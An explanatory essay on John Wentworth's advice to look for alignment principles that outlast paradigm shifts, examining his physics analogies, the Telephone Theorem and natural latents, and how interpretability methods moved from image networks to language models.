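# John Wentworth's advice to seek alignment principles that carry over to the next paradigm

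## What did Wentworth advise, and how does his argument run?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The dominant kind of AI system has changed several times since 2010, and a method devised for one kind may not apply to the next. On 14 January 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who writes on the discussion forum LessWrong as johnswentworth, published a short post there about how to choose research given these changes. The post, *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, advises researchers to keep using their current theoretical framework while aiming for results that will still hold after something else has replaced it.

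The systems in question are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers tune these numbers on examples until the outputs are good. A network's architecture is the way its parts connect. Convolutional networks, which scan a picture for small local patterns, dominated image recognition in the 2010s. The transformer, which dates from 2017, lets each word in a passage draw on other words in it, and it underlies language models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Nobody can simply read off from the tuned numbers what a network has learned. Interpretability researchers try to work that out by examining the network's insides, so a change of architecture affects them more directly than most because it changes what they study.

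LessWrong's moderators curated the post, meaning they selected it for wider attention. The forum later voted on the best writing of 2022. Users had published 5,330 posts that year, of which 168 reached the final ballot and 161 ended with a positive score. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists Wentworth's post in 70th place, outside the top 50 that the site highlights.

A paradigm, in the historian Thomas Kuhn's well-known sense, is the shared framework within which a field works: the concepts its members take for granted, the problems they think worth solving and the methods they trust. Wentworth applies the word to two things. Cameron Berg, a researcher who had written a series of posts on building a paradigm for AI safety, asked in the comments whether Wentworth meant alignment principles that stay useful as AI itself changes, or principles that survive upheavals within a single field.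 Wentworth answered that he meant both.

That answer makes the advice broader and harder to check. Anyone can see when the large companies adopt a new architecture. It is harder to tell when a new theory of alignment has taken hold, and in early 2022 the field arguably had no settled paradigm to replace. Wentworth's review of the year, *The Plan − 2022 Update*, describes a "gradual convergence" toward one. His evidence was that he and two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had all ended up working on roughly the same problem, which he took as the mark of a "proto-paradigm". The two kinds of change can also happen separately, since a theory of alignment might outlast the transformer or collapse while everyone is still using transformers.

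### Why not go straight to the next paradigm?

Wentworth does not drop the current framework and build a better one, even though he already knows it is inadequate, mainly because he lacks the information to tell what the better one would be.

His own research shows the difficulty. He studies abstraction, which is how minds summarise a complicated world in high-level concepts such as "tree", using probability theory, information theory and models of cause and effect. He knows of at least one gap in this framework. Probability theory treats every purely logical question as already answered. It therefore cannot explain how a mathematical concept like addition helps the person who uses it, since much of the benefit is that such questions take less work to answer. Knowing about the gap does not identify a replacement, because many different frameworks might fill it, and Wentworth thinks there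 are too many to search.

A principle narrows that range. If he is confident that some general claim about abstraction is right, then any successor to his framework must reproduce it in some form, and he can discard candidates that do not. His model is physics. Noether's theorem of 1918, which links symmetries to conserved quantities, still held after physicists moved beyond the classical mechanics for which Emmy Noether proved it. He credits such principles with guiding physicists toward quantum mechanics.

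On Wentworth's account, a durable principle is worth having because people can still use it after the paradigm shifts and because it helps them find the new paradigm. The second reason is more ambitious and carries a risk, since a researcher who insists on a principle that the next paradigm abandons will search for that paradigm in the wrong place.

Wentworth's rough rule for when to jump allows for this. He thinks of research as finding the constraints that govern the world, and sees two ways to get stuck. One is to be missing constraints, so that too many possibilities remain open. The work should then feel like wandering in a wide-open space, noticing patterns and looking for simple ways to describe them. The other is to hold a false constraint, probably without having noticed the assumption. Physicists before Einstein did this with Galilean relativity, under which speeds simply add up.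 The work then feels cramped because principles or examples that all look sound conflict, and this feeling is the sign that it is time to give something up.

By this rule Wentworth was right to stay where he was in 2022, because he complained that the space of replacements was too big. It is less clear whether the rule would work for other people. It relies heavily on feelings, and someone who has spent ten years inside a framework may blame the cramped feeling on the difficulty of the subject. The conflicts are easier to share, because if two accepted principles contradict each other, a colleague can check the contradiction on paper.

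### Why not forget about the next paradigm?

The opposite policy is to work with current systems and theories without preparing for what comes later. Wentworth has some sympathy for it, because new frameworks take time to build and the current one is usually the best available in the short run. A startup that has to show growth within six months, for example, should probably just use what it has. But he objects that the long term tends to arrive much sooner than people expect.

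Wentworth had worked in startups for about five years. The companies usually had about two years to show results or shut down, but most of their code usually turned over within about one year, because the company changed direction, redesigned its interface or switched to other tools. The companies mainly kept their knowledge about users, often from A/B tests (in which a company gives two groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do), and occasionally a well-designed library of reusable code. He concluded that such a company should usually spend its first year on things that will leave it better off once everything has turned over.

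A small worked example, which is not Wentworth's own, shows how strongly his two numbers favour lasting work. Suppose a team finishes something half a year in. If the work becomes useless when the code is replaced at the end of the first year, the company gets 0.5 years of use from it. If it stays useful until the funding runs out, the company gets 1.5 years. Lasting work is therefore the better choice if it produces more than a third as much value per year as perishable work. At 35 units a year it yields 52.5 in total, against 50 for perishable work that yields 100 a year. Doubt about what will last weakens the case. If the work has only an even chance of outliving the code, the company can expect one year of use on average, so the work must produce more than half as much value per year. Lasting work has no such advantage in the second year, after the changeover, because no further changeover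 comes before the money runs out.

The example also shows that the argument depends mainly on the assumption that the code will be replaced *before* the deadline. For alignment, the deadline is the arrival of AI systems so capable that failing to align them would be a disaster. Lasting research is more valuable only if the paradigm changes before those systems arrive.

Wentworth claimed that "the next paradigm is less than 5 years away, not more than 20", a forecast that runs until January 2027. He said he was not predicting the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. As evidence for his forecast, he listed the changes of the preceding ten years. The boom in deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, first produced programs that classify images. Attention then moved to programs that generate images,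 including generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces pictures while a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Transformers and language models followed. He thought that even someone who expected transformers to lead all the way to AGI should expect large qualitative shifts along the way, and that work fitted too narrowly to present systems would probably be discarded.

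Later in 2022, in the comments on his yearly update, he wrote that until about 2017 deep learning had looked to him like an ordinary cycle of excitement, which would fade after ten or fifteen years and give way to something else. But transformers arrived after only about five years, before the previous wave had died down. Another five years had now passed, so a naive extrapolation made the next shift due, or even slightly late. He added that he would revise his view considerably if one or two more years passed without a shift. He said himself that he was extrapolating from two intervals, which is very little evidence.

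What he counts as a shift also varies somewhat. In January he included the move from classifying images to generating them. By the end of the year he was asking about changes as large as the transformer, and he left out diffusion models, the newer technique for generating images, because they did not open up whole new classes of applications. The forecast is much easier to satisfy by the January standard. There is no agreed list of shifts to settle the matter. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists chatbots in 2022 and models that reason step by step in 2024 as separate entries.

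### Which principles will last?

The advice is of little use to researchers who cannot tell which principles will last, and Wentworth offers less help with this than one might hope. He mostly trusts instinct. He says the important step is to ask whether one's work will carry over, since people who never ask cannot act on the answer.

Wentworth tries the exercise on his own research, separating the ideas he expects to last from their current formulations. He guesses that his mathematical definition of "redundant information" will probably not survive. He thinks the looser idea behind it, that abstractions summarise information repeated in many places in the world, probably will, along with the principles he derived from it, such as his Telephone Theorem about what happens to information over long distances.

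Wentworth suggests that readers who want something more explicit than instinct examine what drives their intuitions and try to put it into words. His own first attempt yielded two factors, simplicity and generality, and he planned to continue and hoped to find more. He also set a more practical minimum for interpretability, using the example of Chris Olah's team, which had moved from image networks to language models. He advised looking for principles and tools that work on both images and text, and on both convolutional networks and transformers. Researchers can apply this test today without guessing at the future, but passing it shows only that an idea still works after one change.

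The instinct is hard to assess. Wentworth gives no record of earlier guesses, right or wrong, and in hindsight it is easy to feel that anyone in 1920 would have expected Noether's theorem to carry over to the next paradigm. Simplicity and generality are sensible criteria, but plenty of simple and general ideas in the history of science, such as Galilean relativity, turned out to be false.

### Does alignment also need a plan?

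Berg agreed with the post's main claim and thought it important, but he worried about the comparison with natural science. Physicists want to know how the world works, and alignment researchers want to know this too, but in order to prevent a catastrophe caused by AGI. Berg argued that a paradigm for alignment therefore needs both models of reality and some plan for bringing about one sort of future and avoiding another.

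Wentworth replied with an analogy to planning a holiday in Australia. The traveller has to arrange flights, hotels and a rental car in advance. Getting from the airport terminal to the car rental desk is just as necessary, but it needs no planning because it is easy to sort out on arrival. A step can therefore be necessary without deserving attention now. Wentworth proposed asking which parts of alignment are so hard that solving them would make everything else much easier. If those parts all concern how reality works, then alignment research can in principle focus entirely on how reality works.

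Wentworth's reply shows that Berg's conclusion does not follow from necessity alone, but it leaves open whether putting a solution into practice is more like the walk to the rental desk or the flight. Someone who expects AI companies to ignore a good solution, or to adopt it too late, will say it is more like the flight. Wentworth's later comments suggest why he was reluctant to plan for that part. In 2022 he complained that too many plans depend on what "we" should do, when no such "we" will ever do it. He wanted plans to rest on actions the planner can take alone and on what other people will predictably do anyway.

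By the end of 2023, Wentworth had developed this reply further in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, which sets out a sequence of steps: clear up the basic confusions about agency and abstraction, use the results to make interpretability reliable, find a good goal among the AI's own internal concepts, and direct the system toward it. He treats this as only one of many routes that events might take, so he works on "robust bottlenecks", subproblems that block progress on many routes. He gives the example of an engineer in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier out of solid materials. The engineer cannot know which design will work, but quick prototyping and good ways to see the electric fields inside a material would help with almost any of them. Wentworth argues that a subproblem that blocks many known routes is more likely to block routes nobody has thought of yet.

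This applies the January 2022 advice to plans, with a bottleneck that many plans share replacing a principle that many paradigms share. It is also a partial concession to Berg, because somebody has to sketch the plans to find out which subproblems recur across many of them.

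## Do the examples from physics and from his own mathematics support the advice?

Noether's theorem is Wentworth's main evidence that a principle can outlive the paradigm it came from, and on the central point the physics supports him. In classical mechanics the theorem concerns the Lagrangian, a function of a system's positions and velocities from which physicists derive its equations of motion. For a particle on a line, with position x, velocity v and Lagrangian L, the equation is:

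d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x

If the Lagrangian L stays the same when the whole system moves a little to the left or right, then ∂L/∂x is zero, so the particle's momentum, ∂L/∂v, stays constant. Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of the Lagrangian yields a conserved quantity, but her proof only covers systems whose equations of motion come from a Lagrangian.

Quantum mechanics has no such equation for a particle's path, because the particle has no definite path. Its state changes under the Hamiltonian H, an operator that represents total energy. Each continuous symmetry has a generator G, the operator that carries out the corresponding shift or rotation in tiny steps. If G does not itself depend on time, its average measured value changes at this rate:

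d⟨G⟩/dt = (i/ħ) ⟨HG − GH⟩

When the symmetry holds, shifting the system and then letting it evolve gives the same result as letting it evolve and then shifting it. HG and GH are therefore equal, so the right-hand side is zero and the average stays constant. For shifts in position, G is again momentum, so momentum is conserved as before, but the derivation is different and much shorter. In *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, Wentworth calls the quantum version arguably simpler and more elegant than the classical one, which seems fair.

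However, a symmetry of the classical equations sometimes fails in the quantum version of the same theory. Physicists call this an anomaly. Stephen Adler, and separately John Bell and Roman Jackiw, worked out the best-known case in 1969. If a certain classical symmetry had held, a particle called the neutral pion would decay into two photons far more slowly than it does. Noether's principle still holds, since the conservation law fails only because the symmetry does. But a physicist who assumed that all the classical symmetries still held would have predicted the wrong decay rate for the pion.

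Wentworth's historical claim that Noether's theorem and similar principles helped physicists find quantum mechanics is shakier. It is doubtful that the theorem itself helped. Yvette Kosmann-Schwarzbach, a mathematician who wrote a history of its reception, found that physicists rarely cited Noether's paper before the 1950s. Werner Heisenberg, whose 1925 paper began modern quantum mechanics, relied mainly on Niels Bohr's correspondence principle, under which quantum results must approach classical ones for large systems. Heisenberg did check that his scheme conserved energy, so the claim about similar principles holds up better.

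Wentworth imagines a physicist in 1920 betting that some version of Noether's theorem would survive any upheaval. Bohr was about as well placed as anyone to make that bet, but in 1924 he was prepared to give up one of the theorem's main consequences, the strict conservation of energy. He, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy balances only on average, over many atomic events. Experiments the next year refuted the proposal by showing that energy balances in individual collisions.

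Special relativity is a better example of principles guiding a search. Physicists working on electricity and magnetism had already found the Lorentz transformations, the equations that relate the measurements of observers in relative motion. Wentworth says that Einstein "just" reinterpreted them, and that nobody would have found the theory without them.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's own work is a small test of whether he can pick durable principles, because in January 2022 he wrote down which parts of it he expected to last. One was a result he had published in 2021 in *The Telephone Theorem*.

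Call the original message M₀ and the later versions M₁, M₂ and so on, where each player hears only the version just before. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ measures, in bits, how much hearing Mₙ tells you about M₀. It can never increase along the line, because players know nothing about the original except through the version they heard. Since it also cannot fall below zero, it must approach a limit, and close to that limit each step loses almost no information. Any information that survives in the long run is therefore passed on almost perfectly.

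Suppose the message is two bits, each set by a fair coin flip. Each player copies the right-hand bit correctly but flips the left-hand bit with probability 0.1. The left-hand bit carries 0.53 bits of information about its original value after one step, 0.32 after two and 0.008 after ten. The right-hand bit carries 1 bit throughout, so the total falls from 2 bits towards 1. The first step destroys 0.47 bits and the tenth only about 0.005.

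Wentworth also showed that perfectly preserved information has to travel in a deterministic constraint, his term for a function of each message that always equals some function of the next. In the game this is the right-hand bit. In a sealed box of gas it is the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. The molecules collide chaotically, so any uncertainty about their positions and speeds grows until nothing about the starting state except these three quantities helps with prediction. This is how Wentworth explains why people describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. He believes most human concepts are likewise summaries of the information that reaches distant places.

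The constraint does not have to be exact at any step. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two slightly inaccurate copies of a piece of string, throws away the original, and repeats this with each copy. No string keeps exactly the original length, but the average length changes less and less as the strings multiply. In the limit, the average estimates the original length as accurately as one direct copy would have.

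The theorem puts no limit on how large the surviving summary is. If the players copied both bits perfectly, the theorem would still hold, even though nobody would have simplified anything. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) make this point in *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to *Natural Abstractions*. Their paper also proves the theorem formally and critiques Wentworth's programme at length. Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as a reason to expect small summaries, but he conceded that this expectation was an intuition from physics and arguably not true in general.

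Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had hoped to develop similar ideas himself, was harsher. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, Soares (2023) called the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" and complained that the Telephone Theorem applies only to infinitely long chains, whereas real ones end. In a finite chain, a two-bit message can pass through at most twenty steps that each destroy a tenth of a bit or more, so most steps in a very long chain destroy less than that. But this limit doesn't show where the more damaging steps are. Wentworth replied that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty" of extending his results to finite approximations, though he doubted that this fully explained the disagreement. Another commenter, who had asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, did not feel misled, because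 Wentworth had always told him that the mathematics was not yet robust.

### Natural latents

This trouble with approximation led to a new formulation. In late 2023 Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell introduced natural latents in *Natural Latents: The Math*, which describes a good treatment of approximation as "a major piece missing previously". A latent is a variable that people do not observe directly but use to explain what they do observe, such as the bias of a die. Given two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

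- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A die of unknown bias, rolled a thousand times, nearly meets both conditions. Either half of the rolls gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, and for someone who already knows the bias, the first 500 rolls don't help predict the other 500.

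The two-bit game shows why this handles approximation better. Let X₁ be the original message, X₂ the message some steps later, and Λ the right-hand bit. Redundancy holds exactly, because Λ can be read off either message. Mediation fails by the amount of information the left-hand bit still carries about the original message, which is 0.53 bits after one step and 0.008 bits after ten. So the right-hand bit is a poor natural latent at first and a very good one later, and the size of the mediation error measures how good it is at each step.

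Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use these conditions to ask when one thinker's concepts must be translatable into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Anyone who knew Bob's latent could then calculate Alice's.

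The proof is short in outline. If Alice's latent is redundant, then X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information about it. Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so it must contain that information too. For the converse, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so she must be able to calculate her latent from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means.

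The result also tolerates small errors. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch.

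When Wentworth and Lorell introduced the paper on the Alignment Forum, they called their attempt from a year earlier "mediocre". It had used a weaker form of redundancy, in which each part reveals as much about the latent as both parts together but need not fix its exact value. They conjectured that wherever a latent of this weaker kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too. After four months they published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step was invalid and they could not repair it. Researchers looking for a replacement proof reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that numerical evidence still favoured the conjecture, and a new proof came a year after the failed one. Here too a claim held up after its first proof failed, although the paradigm had not changed in the meantime.

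### How good was his guess?

In January 2022 Wentworth expected to drop his definition of redundant information but keep the looser idea behind it. He published the definition a month later. It defines redundant information as the information about the starting state that remains after each variable is repeatedly redrawn at random, given all the others. Within two years his main tool was natural latents, which have redundancy as one of their two conditions. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* still uses the resampling procedure, but only as a method of constructing natural latents.

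The Telephone Theorem lasted as well. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) lists it and natural latents among the pieces Wentworth considers "nailed down to varying extents". In the new wording, information that travels a nontrivial distance must be *approximately* conserved.

Wentworth's guess was right, but it was an easy one. He decided which of his own ideas to keep, and he was unlikely to drop the ones he had just called durable. More importantly, he still works within the framework of probability and information theory, which he had said was too narrow. His principles have survived a change of definitions within that framework, a much smaller change than the move from classical to quantum physics. Somewhat more independent evidence comes from *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, in which another researcher reproves the main 2025 theorem without Wentworth and Lorell's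 diagrams.

The 2025 update acknowledges several gaps. Natural latents help to identify which information matters at a distance, but they are much less help in working out how a mind should represent it. They may show which variables belong in a high-level law, such as the gas law, but not what the law is. They also don't provide an efficient way to fill in plausible small-scale detail from a high-level description. Wentworth understands even less about how patterns in the world end up inside a trained neural network. He and Lorell now spend most of their time looking for the "next foothold".

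Attempts to use the mathematics have mostly disappointed. Wentworth and a colleague tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, but the attempt basically failed. He was happier with an early experiment on a small image network. In late 2023 and early 2024, he and Lorell spent three or four months on an image editor for altering natural latents inside an image-generating network. The editor worked badly, they learned little from it, and they came to see the project as a major mistake. Several weeks on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable. By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that alignment would soon settle into a paradigm, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

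One commenter on the 2025 update blamed the method, saying that Wentworth leapt from a few particular cases to the most general claims, an error Francis Bacon attributed to the followers of Aristotle. Bacon wanted scientists to work up to such claims gradually, through intermediate laws. The commenter thought natural latents lumped together things that differ in important ways, such as one particular rigid object and the general category "tree". Another commenter doubted that good concepts have a formula any more than a strong economy does.

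Wentworth had answered something like the second objection in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, where he argues that simple, general definitions can work even in a messy world. His example is an engineer who wants to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. If she ensures only that the signal has zero correlation with the secrets, a clever spy can use subtler statistics. If the signal has zero mutual information with them, no method of analysis will help the spy. This is a good example of a definition that holds up under pressure, but it does not show that "tree" has one. The cases that natural latents handle well, like gases and dice, are ones that scientists had already reduced to a few numbers, so Bacon's complaint seems largely right for now.

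### Can anyone pick the survivors in advance?

Natural latents might improve on the instinct that Wentworth recommended in 2022. If a concept in today's theory is a natural latent, the theory's successor must be able to express it, and Wentworth and Lorell see this as "a potential way to check that their work is likely to carry forward". The guarantee holds only if the successor divides the world into the same two parts, makes the same predictions about them and fully explains the connection between them, and nobody can check these conditions beforehand. And it covers variables, whereas the advice was about principles. Temperature can be a natural latent, but Noether's theorem is a claim about how laws and quantities are related, and the 2025 update lists such relations as unfinished.

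Researchers therefore still have to use their judgement to pick principles that will last, and the study of heat shows how hard that can be. In 1824 Sadi Carnot argued that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. He reasoned from the theory that heat is an indestructible fluid, caloric, which drives an engine by falling from hot to cold as water drives a mill. Caloric does not exist, and engines turn some of their heat into work, but Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson rebuilt Carnot's principle without it in the early 1850s. A physicist in 1824 who looked for simplicity and generality would probably have picked the conservation of heat as well, and as late as 1849 Thomson was reluctant to abandon it. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from cases like this in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that people identify the sound parts of an old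 theory by checking which ones the new theory kept, while the scientists who held the old theory often thought the discarded parts were indispensable. A researcher who guesses somewhat better than chance would still gain from following Wentworth's advice. But famous survivors such as Noether's theorem are no evidence that people can guess that well, because nobody has counted the equally promising principles that failed.

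## Did interpretability work on image models carry over to language models?

Chris Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020 and then co-founded the AI company Anthropic. At OpenAI the team had mainly studied a network that recognises photographs, and at Anthropic Olah turned to transformers that produce text. Wentworth cited this change as a cautionary example. As far as he could tell, Olah's team had restarted from "roughly square zero". He supposed some hard-to-describe skills had carried over, and he expected a similar loss at the next paradigm shift.

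One commenter thought this was a bad example, because Olah's team had made a lot of progress on transformers in a short time. The commenter said this was probably because skills and principles from the image work had helped, and named circuits and universality as two such principles. Wentworth did not reply. The commenter was right about the speed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) presented about a year's work on language models, and it came out three weeks before Wentworth's post. But nobody knows how fast a team with no experience of image networks would have progressed, so comparing the ideas themselves is more informative.

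### What did the team learn from images?

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that Google researchers published in 2014. Each of its neurons computes one number, its activation, from the activations in the previous layer. The weights determine how strongly each earlier neuron raises or lowers that number. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) made three claims about networks like this one: they contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect the features, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks, which is called universality.

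A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a car or a floppy ear. Olah says in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that he has no compelling definition. He suspects that a feature is a basic unit of the network's computation, whether or not a person would recognise it. A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that join them. InceptionV1's car detector, for example, responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The team studied the curve detectors most closely, and understood them well enough to write the weights for a working replacement by hand.

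The evidence for universality was strongest for simple visual features. In the 80,000 Hours episode *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that the same curve-like features, joined by the same circuits, kept forming in networks with different architectures and training data. The early layers of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, also resembled those of other vision networks, but its later layers did not. One neuron there responded to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and even the written word "lemon". Olah also acknowledged that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

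### What did it have to build for transformers?

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds its results to these lists, and Elhage and colleagues call the running totals the residual stream. Some layers, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), work on one token at a time and consist of neurons much like those in InceptionV1. The others consist of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones and have no counterpart in convolutional networks.

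To make sense of the heads, Elhage and colleagues rewrote the standard equations. If xⱼ is the list of numbers for token j, a head adds this to token i:

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

An attention head uses one pair of matrices to compute Aᵢⱼ, which is how much token i draws on token j. The product of another pair, W_O W_V, determines what the head copies. A researcher can therefore study which tokens a head draws on separately from what it copies. In very small models, Elhage and colleagues could multiply out the whole network into a sum with one term for each path from input to output. This reduces a model with a single attention layer to tables that show how an earlier token and the current token together change the odds of the next token.

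In models with two attention layers, the team found a mechanism called the induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later has "Ada" again. A head in the first layer has already marked "Lovelace" with the information that the word before it was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head uses that mark to locate "Lovelace" and makes it more likely as the next word. The team also found induction heads in much larger models, where they seem to help the model learn from patterns in the text it is given.

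Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of these small models, partly because they had made much less progress on understanding them. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. So the old approach of reading individual neurons did worst on the part of the transformer that most resembles an image network, and the progress came where the team had to invent new mathematics. This is fairly good evidence for Wentworth's advice. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach "needs to be significantly rethought" for language models.

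The general strategy did carry over, though. In both cases the researchers looked for meaningful units and then traced through the weights how those units produce the network's behaviour. A LessWrong post welcoming the paper, *Transformer Circuits*, described it as the circuits style of interpretability applied to language models, and Olah describes attention heads as a new basic unit alongside features and weights. It is fair to say that the equations went back to "square zero", but an exaggeration to say the same of the research programme.

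### What passes Wentworth's minimum test?

Wentworth requires, at minimum, that a principle work on both image and text models. Individual circuits don't meet this requirement, since a curve detector is no use to a network that only reads text, but the circuit method does in the loose form just described.

The idea of features as directions also carries over to language models. The activations of a layer with n neurons are a point in n-dimensional space, and a feature can be any direction in that space, that is, any fixed mixture of neurons. Researchers can hardly avoid this view for the residual stream, because it has no neurons. The view also fits InceptionV1, where some feature directions happen to line up with single neurons.

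Some neurons do not match a single feature. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah attributed such neurons to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping mixtures. His team showed that small artificial networks do this, packing as many as five features into two dimensions.

This can work, but only if features are rare. Suppose a network represents five features as directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, each of its neighbours reads 0.31, and the network can ignore anything up to that level. But if two features that are *not* neighbours are present together, each reads only 0.19, so the network misses both and wrongly detects the absent feature between them, which reads 0.62. If each feature occurs independently in one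 input in a hundred, two or more occur together in only about one input in a thousand.

Superposition seemed to carry over very well, since Olah reports seeing even more of it in transformers than in image networks. It also gave researchers a reason to build a new tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

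where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. There are usually several times as many directions as neurons. In the basic version, training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the fᵢ, so that only a few features are active for any one input. The researchers then look at what sets off each feature, in the hope that it will have a single clear meaning.

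Several groups applied sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) then applied them to the original image network. She trained them on about five billion activations, sampled from ten positions in each training image. Her autoencoders covered the first five layers that Olah's team had studied, with two to eight times as many features as neurons.

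The earlier work had found curve detectors for some orientations but not others. Gorton tested her features on artificial curves and found new detectors that filled several of the gaps. She also looked at a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover "double curve" feature. When she raised the penalty, the leftover feature shrank and the ordinary ones grew, which suggests that the leftover feature was a flaw in the autoencoder.

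This is a clear pass, on a network that researchers already knew very well. However, Gorton calls her paper a very early report, and she doesn't try to show systematically that her examples are typical. InceptionV1's later layers divide into parallel branches, and she had assumed each feature would stay within one, but further experiments showed that many spread across several. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work with a sparse autoencoder variant that allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once.

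Sparse autoencoders are based on dictionary learning, a method older than any of these networks. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a version of it in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to pictures. This general method from outside the field moved between architectures more easily than the neuron-by-neuron approach, much as Wentworth's preference for generality would suggest.

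### Can a mistake carry over too?

A tool can pass Wentworth's test merely because it produces attractive results whatever it is applied to. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Under the standard statistics of the time, areas of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders and other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. They want researchers to test every explanation against specific alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

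By that standard, Gorton's curves are better evidence than her other examples, because she could vary the angle of a curve and check the response. She did not run the same procedure on an untrained copy of InceptionV1, which would have been a useful comparison.

Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the original circuits and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, raised a more basic challenge in October 2026. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. *Zoom In* had described a car feature that seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons and stored there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he never saw a second example.

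His other evidence comes from retraining the network. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original. Cammarata made some ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things in one neuron.

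He thinks most of the remaining mixed neurons, in both image and language models, start with one idea and expand from it. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". From a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

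Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Critics can also point out that the artificial networks do use superposition, so the disagreement is about how much of it large models contain. If Cammarata is right, the image team's original habit of reading neurons was sound, but it misexplained the difficult ones and carried that mistake over to language models. Wentworth's minimum test would not have caught the mistake, because superposition appeared to explain the mixed neurons in both image and language models.

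testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, reports a related result from Goodfire: removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The post's author finds the work well thought through, but regrets that outsiders cannot check it on commercial models with secret architectures. The author expects at least some of it to apply there, perhaps until a fully recurrent architecture, which would process text through a memory that it keeps updating, becomes the norm.

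### Do different networks settle on the same features?

Researchers have already compared transformers with some recurrent models, including Mamba, a language model with no attention heads. Mamba reads text in order and keeps a fixed-size running memory, so it is a harder test of interpretability methods developed on transformers than another transformer would be. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and a transformer with 160 million. For each feature in one model, they looked for the feature in the other whose activations rose and fell most similarly on the same text. Most features had a similar partner.

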